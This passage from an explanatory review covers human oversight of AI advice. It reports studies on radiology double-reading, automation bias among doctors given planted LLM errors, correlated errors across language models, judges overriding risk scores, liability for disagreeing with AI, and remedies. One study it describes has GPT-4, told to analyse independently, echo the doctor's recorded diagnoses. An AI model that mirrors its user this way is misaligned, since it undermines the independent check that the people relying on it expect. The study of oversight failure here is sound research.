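Radiologists took the alerts in the nationwide German system more seriously, and accepted 48% of them. They had good reason to, since about 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 1% of the extra cases in the other two studies. Radiologists may consider an AI's alerts more carefully when they are fewer and more accurate, although the cases in this system may also have been easier to recognise as cancer. The radiologist who reconsidered each X-ray was the one who had read it as normal, so this was not an independent second opinion.

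The AI can also miss cancers, as it did with 13 of the 115 found in the study by Lehnen and colleagues. The radiologists' first readings of the X-rays were independent because they had no access to the AI's results, and the two readers between them caught all 13. The researchers estimate that the AI and a single average reader would have found 111 of the 115, so one reader would have caught about nine of the AI's 13 misses. Both figures overstate the humans' performance, because the count excludes any cancer that the AI and both readers missed.

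## What changes when the second human has seen the AI's answer

The tie-breakers in the previous section had not seen the AI's answer. In practice, someone who wants a second opinion on a major decision usually shows the advisor the AI's plan, often with its reasons. Official safeguards tend to work this way too. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes that job as monitoring a system and its output and stepping in when something is wrong.

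An advisor who sees the AI's answer may *anchor* on it, using it as the starting point for their own thinking, or defer to it because they know the AI is usually right. An advisor who never sees the answer can still lose their independence by consulting the same chatbot or a similar one. Someone who copies a good AI will often give better answers than they would alone, but their agreement then adds no new evidence that the plan is sound.

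### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Both effects appear in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 exam-style questions, saw an AI's answer with links to medical sources, and then answered again. The AI ran on Llama 4 Scout, a model well behind today's best. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Readers can also use the published counts to calculate how accurate the doctors were when the AI was wrong.

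| | AI right (644 answers) | AI wrong (92 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right before seeing the AI's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Doctor right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

After seeing the AI's answer, the doctors changed 104 wrong answers to right ones and 17 right answers to wrong ones. This is a good result if the aim is to get as many answers right as possible, but the doctors were much worse at catching the AI's mistakes once they had seen its answer. When a doctor's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong, the doctor never went on to find the right one. The doctors would also have scored higher, at 87.5%, by copying the AI every time.

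In the 48 cases where the doctor was right and the AI wrong, doctors who thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer kept their own 23 times out of 25. Those who thought a source did support it kept their own only 8 times out of 23. Chanda and colleagues did not assign these judgments at random, so the AI's wrong answers may have been more plausible in the second group. Still, a friend or lawyer may find it harder to reject a bad plan from an AI when it comes with references.

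Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases after taking a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice.

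After adjustment, the gap was 14 points, which would mean about 28 points on each altered case if the other three were unaffected. However, the comparison group had good advice on every case, so part of the gap comes from missing out on good advice. The trial doesn't show that doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have with none. A study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, did find that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the harm.

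### Deference and effort

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people online checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves and made four of the last seven wrong. Half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them.

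The participants who had to do this extra work rejected fewer figures, both incorrect and correct. They missed more errors as a result, but their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. The same shift toward acceptance could do more harm in a second opinion on a major decision, where missing an error is usually worse than querying something that turns out to be right.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether early accuracy makes people defer to the AI. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this made no difference to how they treated the rest. Three examples may be too few, or people may not have noticed the errors. Participants' attitudes mattered more, and those who liked AI missed more of its mistakes.

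How well participants handled wrong suggestions depended heavily on the kind of error. They correctly handled about 82% of the suggestions with garbled numbers and 77% of those taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which emissions to count. Similarly, a friend who checks an AI's plan for selling a house may notice a wrong date but not that a tax exemption doesn't apply.

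Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three Dutch experiments on public-sector decisions, the last of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than an equivalent one from a human expert.

Radiologists were even more skeptical of the AI in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026). Four radiologists read the breast X-rays of 220 women after seeing the marks of a first reader, either a colleague or an AI. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds that the radiologist would decide correctly were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI, mainly because the radiologists dismissed its false alarms. The AI raised many of these, and final accuracy was still lower when it read first (81%, compared with 85% after a human).

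Across both kinds of first reader, the radiologists removed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of the 52 cancers the first reader had missed. These cancers may have been hard for anyone to see. It may also be easier to reject a mark on the screen than to notice a missing one. If so, a second opinion would be better at removing bad steps from an AI's plan than at finding what the plan leaves out.

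Reviewers can also give an AI's answer too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study in which help from an AI that outperformed 78% of the radiologists did not improve their average accuracy. Radiologists' tendency to underweight the AI's predictions helps explain this result.

Asking several people together may not help either. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups with individuals who predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, although they were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation. A family that discusses a chatbot's plan together may therefore be no better at rejecting a bad one than a single relative.

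### Advisors who consult a similar AI

If an advisor asks a different chatbot about the plan, how much that helps depends on how often the two chatbots make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched a third of the time.

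Models from the same company shared somewhat more errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another, the grader usually overrated models weaker than itself, partly because it marked mistakes as correct when it had made the same ones. Similarly, a second chatbot asked to check the first one's plan may approve a mistake that both would make.

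The overlap was even greater in a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote among them was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Neither study had people answer the same questions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also agree on wrong answers more often than chance predicts. The figures show that a second AI is a weak check, but they don't show how much better a human would be.

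Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a similar overlap in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. If three equally accurate advisors have an error correlation of r, averaging their estimates multiplies the spread of the errors by

√((1 + 2r)/3)

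At a correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, averaging all three answers would reduce the spread by only 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.2, averaging three forecasts would reduce the spread by 32%.

But 0.77 exaggerates how far the models share mistakes, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two perfect forecasters both give a 30% chance to each of ten events, and three of them happen, their errors are identical, so their correlation is 1 even though neither forecaster has made a mistake.

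It is less clear how much human advisors have absorbed the models' errors. Spiro looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch, and found no detectable shift toward the models' forecasts beyond what movement toward the truth would explain. This is weak reassurance because the comparison began only about two months after the launch, it had little power to detect a small effect, and the site's forecasters were much more accurate than the models.

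Suppose, for illustration, that a friend who thinks for themselves would object to 70% of the bad plans an AI has approved, while another chatbot would object to only 20% because it misses most of the same problems. If half of all friends pass on another chatbot's answer, friends as a whole will object to 45%. The person asking can't tell which kind of friend they have unless they ask how the friend reached their view.

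### Reviewers who caught most of the mistakes

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that seeing the AI's answer did not stop reviewers from catching its errors. A court issues a default judgment for the party that sued when the other side never responds. In Los Angeles, court staff spend about four minutes checking each request in a debt case against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 granted requests and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused them.

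The researchers then trained 66 law students to review such cases, giving them up to ten minutes for each. Half worked alone, and half saw recommendations from an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which quoted the passages it relied on. The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted a few where students working alone tended to be right.

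The assisted students also rejected more bad requests. In 18 reviews where the creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, the assisted students rejected the request 17 times and the others 11 times. For the most serious defects, they rejected 9 and 8 out of 11, too few cases to show a difference. Unlike the dermatologists, the assisted students were slightly more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, though these differences could be due to chance.

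The result was probably better because the students could check the AI's claims quickly. If the assistant gave 4 December 2022 as the date of the debtor's last payment, it also showed the sentence in the file that contained the date. A diagnosis is harder to check this way, because a medical source can be accurate and relevant without establishing what is wrong with a particular patient. The students also had a checklist and 80 minutes of training in the task itself. Most people who give second opinions on personal decisions have neither, but the person deciding can still ask the AI to list the facts its plan depends on and give an advisor the documents needed to check them.

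### Do overrides improve decisions?

American courts have used risk scores for years when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and the people who make these decisions often overrule the scores. Most scores come from simple formulas with a few inputs, such as age and criminal history. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of this research, reports how well the scores did in validation studies of pretrial tools. When a random defendant who went on to reoffend or miss a court date was compared with a random one who didn't, the first had the higher score about 64% to 73% of the time.

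In the only randomised field trial to date, with 1,891 cases, courts followed the score's recommendation 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongly lenient and wrongly harsh decisions did not differ significantly from those of courts that did not see the score. One analysis of the trial found that relying on the score alone would have led to more wrong decisions than the courts made, and to cash bail too often, so the courts had good reason not to follow it in every case.

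Other evidence is less favorable to the courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a more advanced algorithm could have cut crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The courts released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In a study of sentencing, overrides tended to lengthen the sentences of Black defendants.

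Some people also override AI advice better than others. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 court judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm. These judges seemed to use relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. All such comparisons are uncertain because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

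An advisor's willingness to overrule an AI is a poor sign of whether they are a useful check on it, unless they know something relevant that the AI didn't.

### The penalty for overruling an AI that was right

Professional advisors may also think about how a disagreement with the AI would look afterwards. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

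When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient against the radiologist from half to a third.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a follow-up with 282 people, compared two versions of a case in which the AI found the bleeding and the radiologist missed it. 75% of jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also looked at it beforehand. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so jurors seem to have given credit for an independent opinion even though it was wrong.

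Researcher Grayson Baird warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then undergo unnecessary tests. An earlier study of 2,000 US adults, reported by Health Imaging, found that doctors reduced their risk of being held liable by following an AI's advice to give standard care, but not by rejecting its advice to depart from standard care.

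These are reactions to short written cases, without the expert witnesses and deliberation of a real trial, and they concern doctors who dismissed an AI's warning. By contrast, when an accountant objects to a plan that an AI has approved, a client who drops the plan may never learn that it would have worked. Fear of liability could then make the accountant too cautious rather than too deferential, but these experiments did not test that.

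### What the remedies achieve and cost

The simplest remedy is for the advisor to record a judgment before seeing the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the order with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on written cases. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis and revising. The gap between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did about 9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

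Answering first took about a minute longer per case, though this difference could also be due to chance. Scores were probably lower because doctors rejected good advice, since the AI scored almost 90% on its own. Because the AI made so few errors, the trial provided little evidence on whether answering first protects people from them. Chanda's dermatologists had all answered first, but they gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted.

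Recording an opinion first can also backfire if the AI then sees it. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently, but in a sample of cases where it had the doctor's answers, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. An advisor who writes down an opinion should therefore keep it out of the chat until the AI has answered.

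Hiding the AI's view from the advisor altogether keeps the second opinion more independent, but requires someone to review the whole decision from scratch. Tie-breakers who hadn't seen the AI's answer overturned fewer of its right answers than people who received its advice, but also corrected fewer of its wrong ones. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested a system that sometimes withheld the AI's advice. Withholding it helped in some cases where the AI was wrong, but may have taught people to trust the AI too little.

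The dermatologists' first answers show how many false alarms hiding the AI's view would produce. They contradicted the AI in at least 219 cases where one of the two was right, and the AI was wrong in 48 of those, or 22%. Always accepting the doctor's answer would therefore be a bad rule. Investigating each disagreement would make sense if missing an AI error were worse than doing about four or five checks. An advisor can also see the AI's answer later and revise, as long as the person who asked keeps the first opinion too, because the revision may leave out some of its objections.

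Warnings about the AI's accuracy are quicker. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained errors planted by the researchers. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary use, because advice is wrong less often and because other models can spot a planted error more easily than one they would have made themselves.

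Another option is to have someone argue against the plan. Chiang, Lu and colleagues gave this role to a chatbot in group discussions in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). They found some evidence that groups relied on an AI's recommendation more appropriately when the chatbot challenged it, and participants generally did not find the task much more work. But a devil's advocate has to object to good plans as well as bad ones. In the film-review experiments by Lu and colleagues, mistaken objections reduced reliance on the AI almost as much as correct ones, so an advocate is most useful when the objections are specific enough to check.
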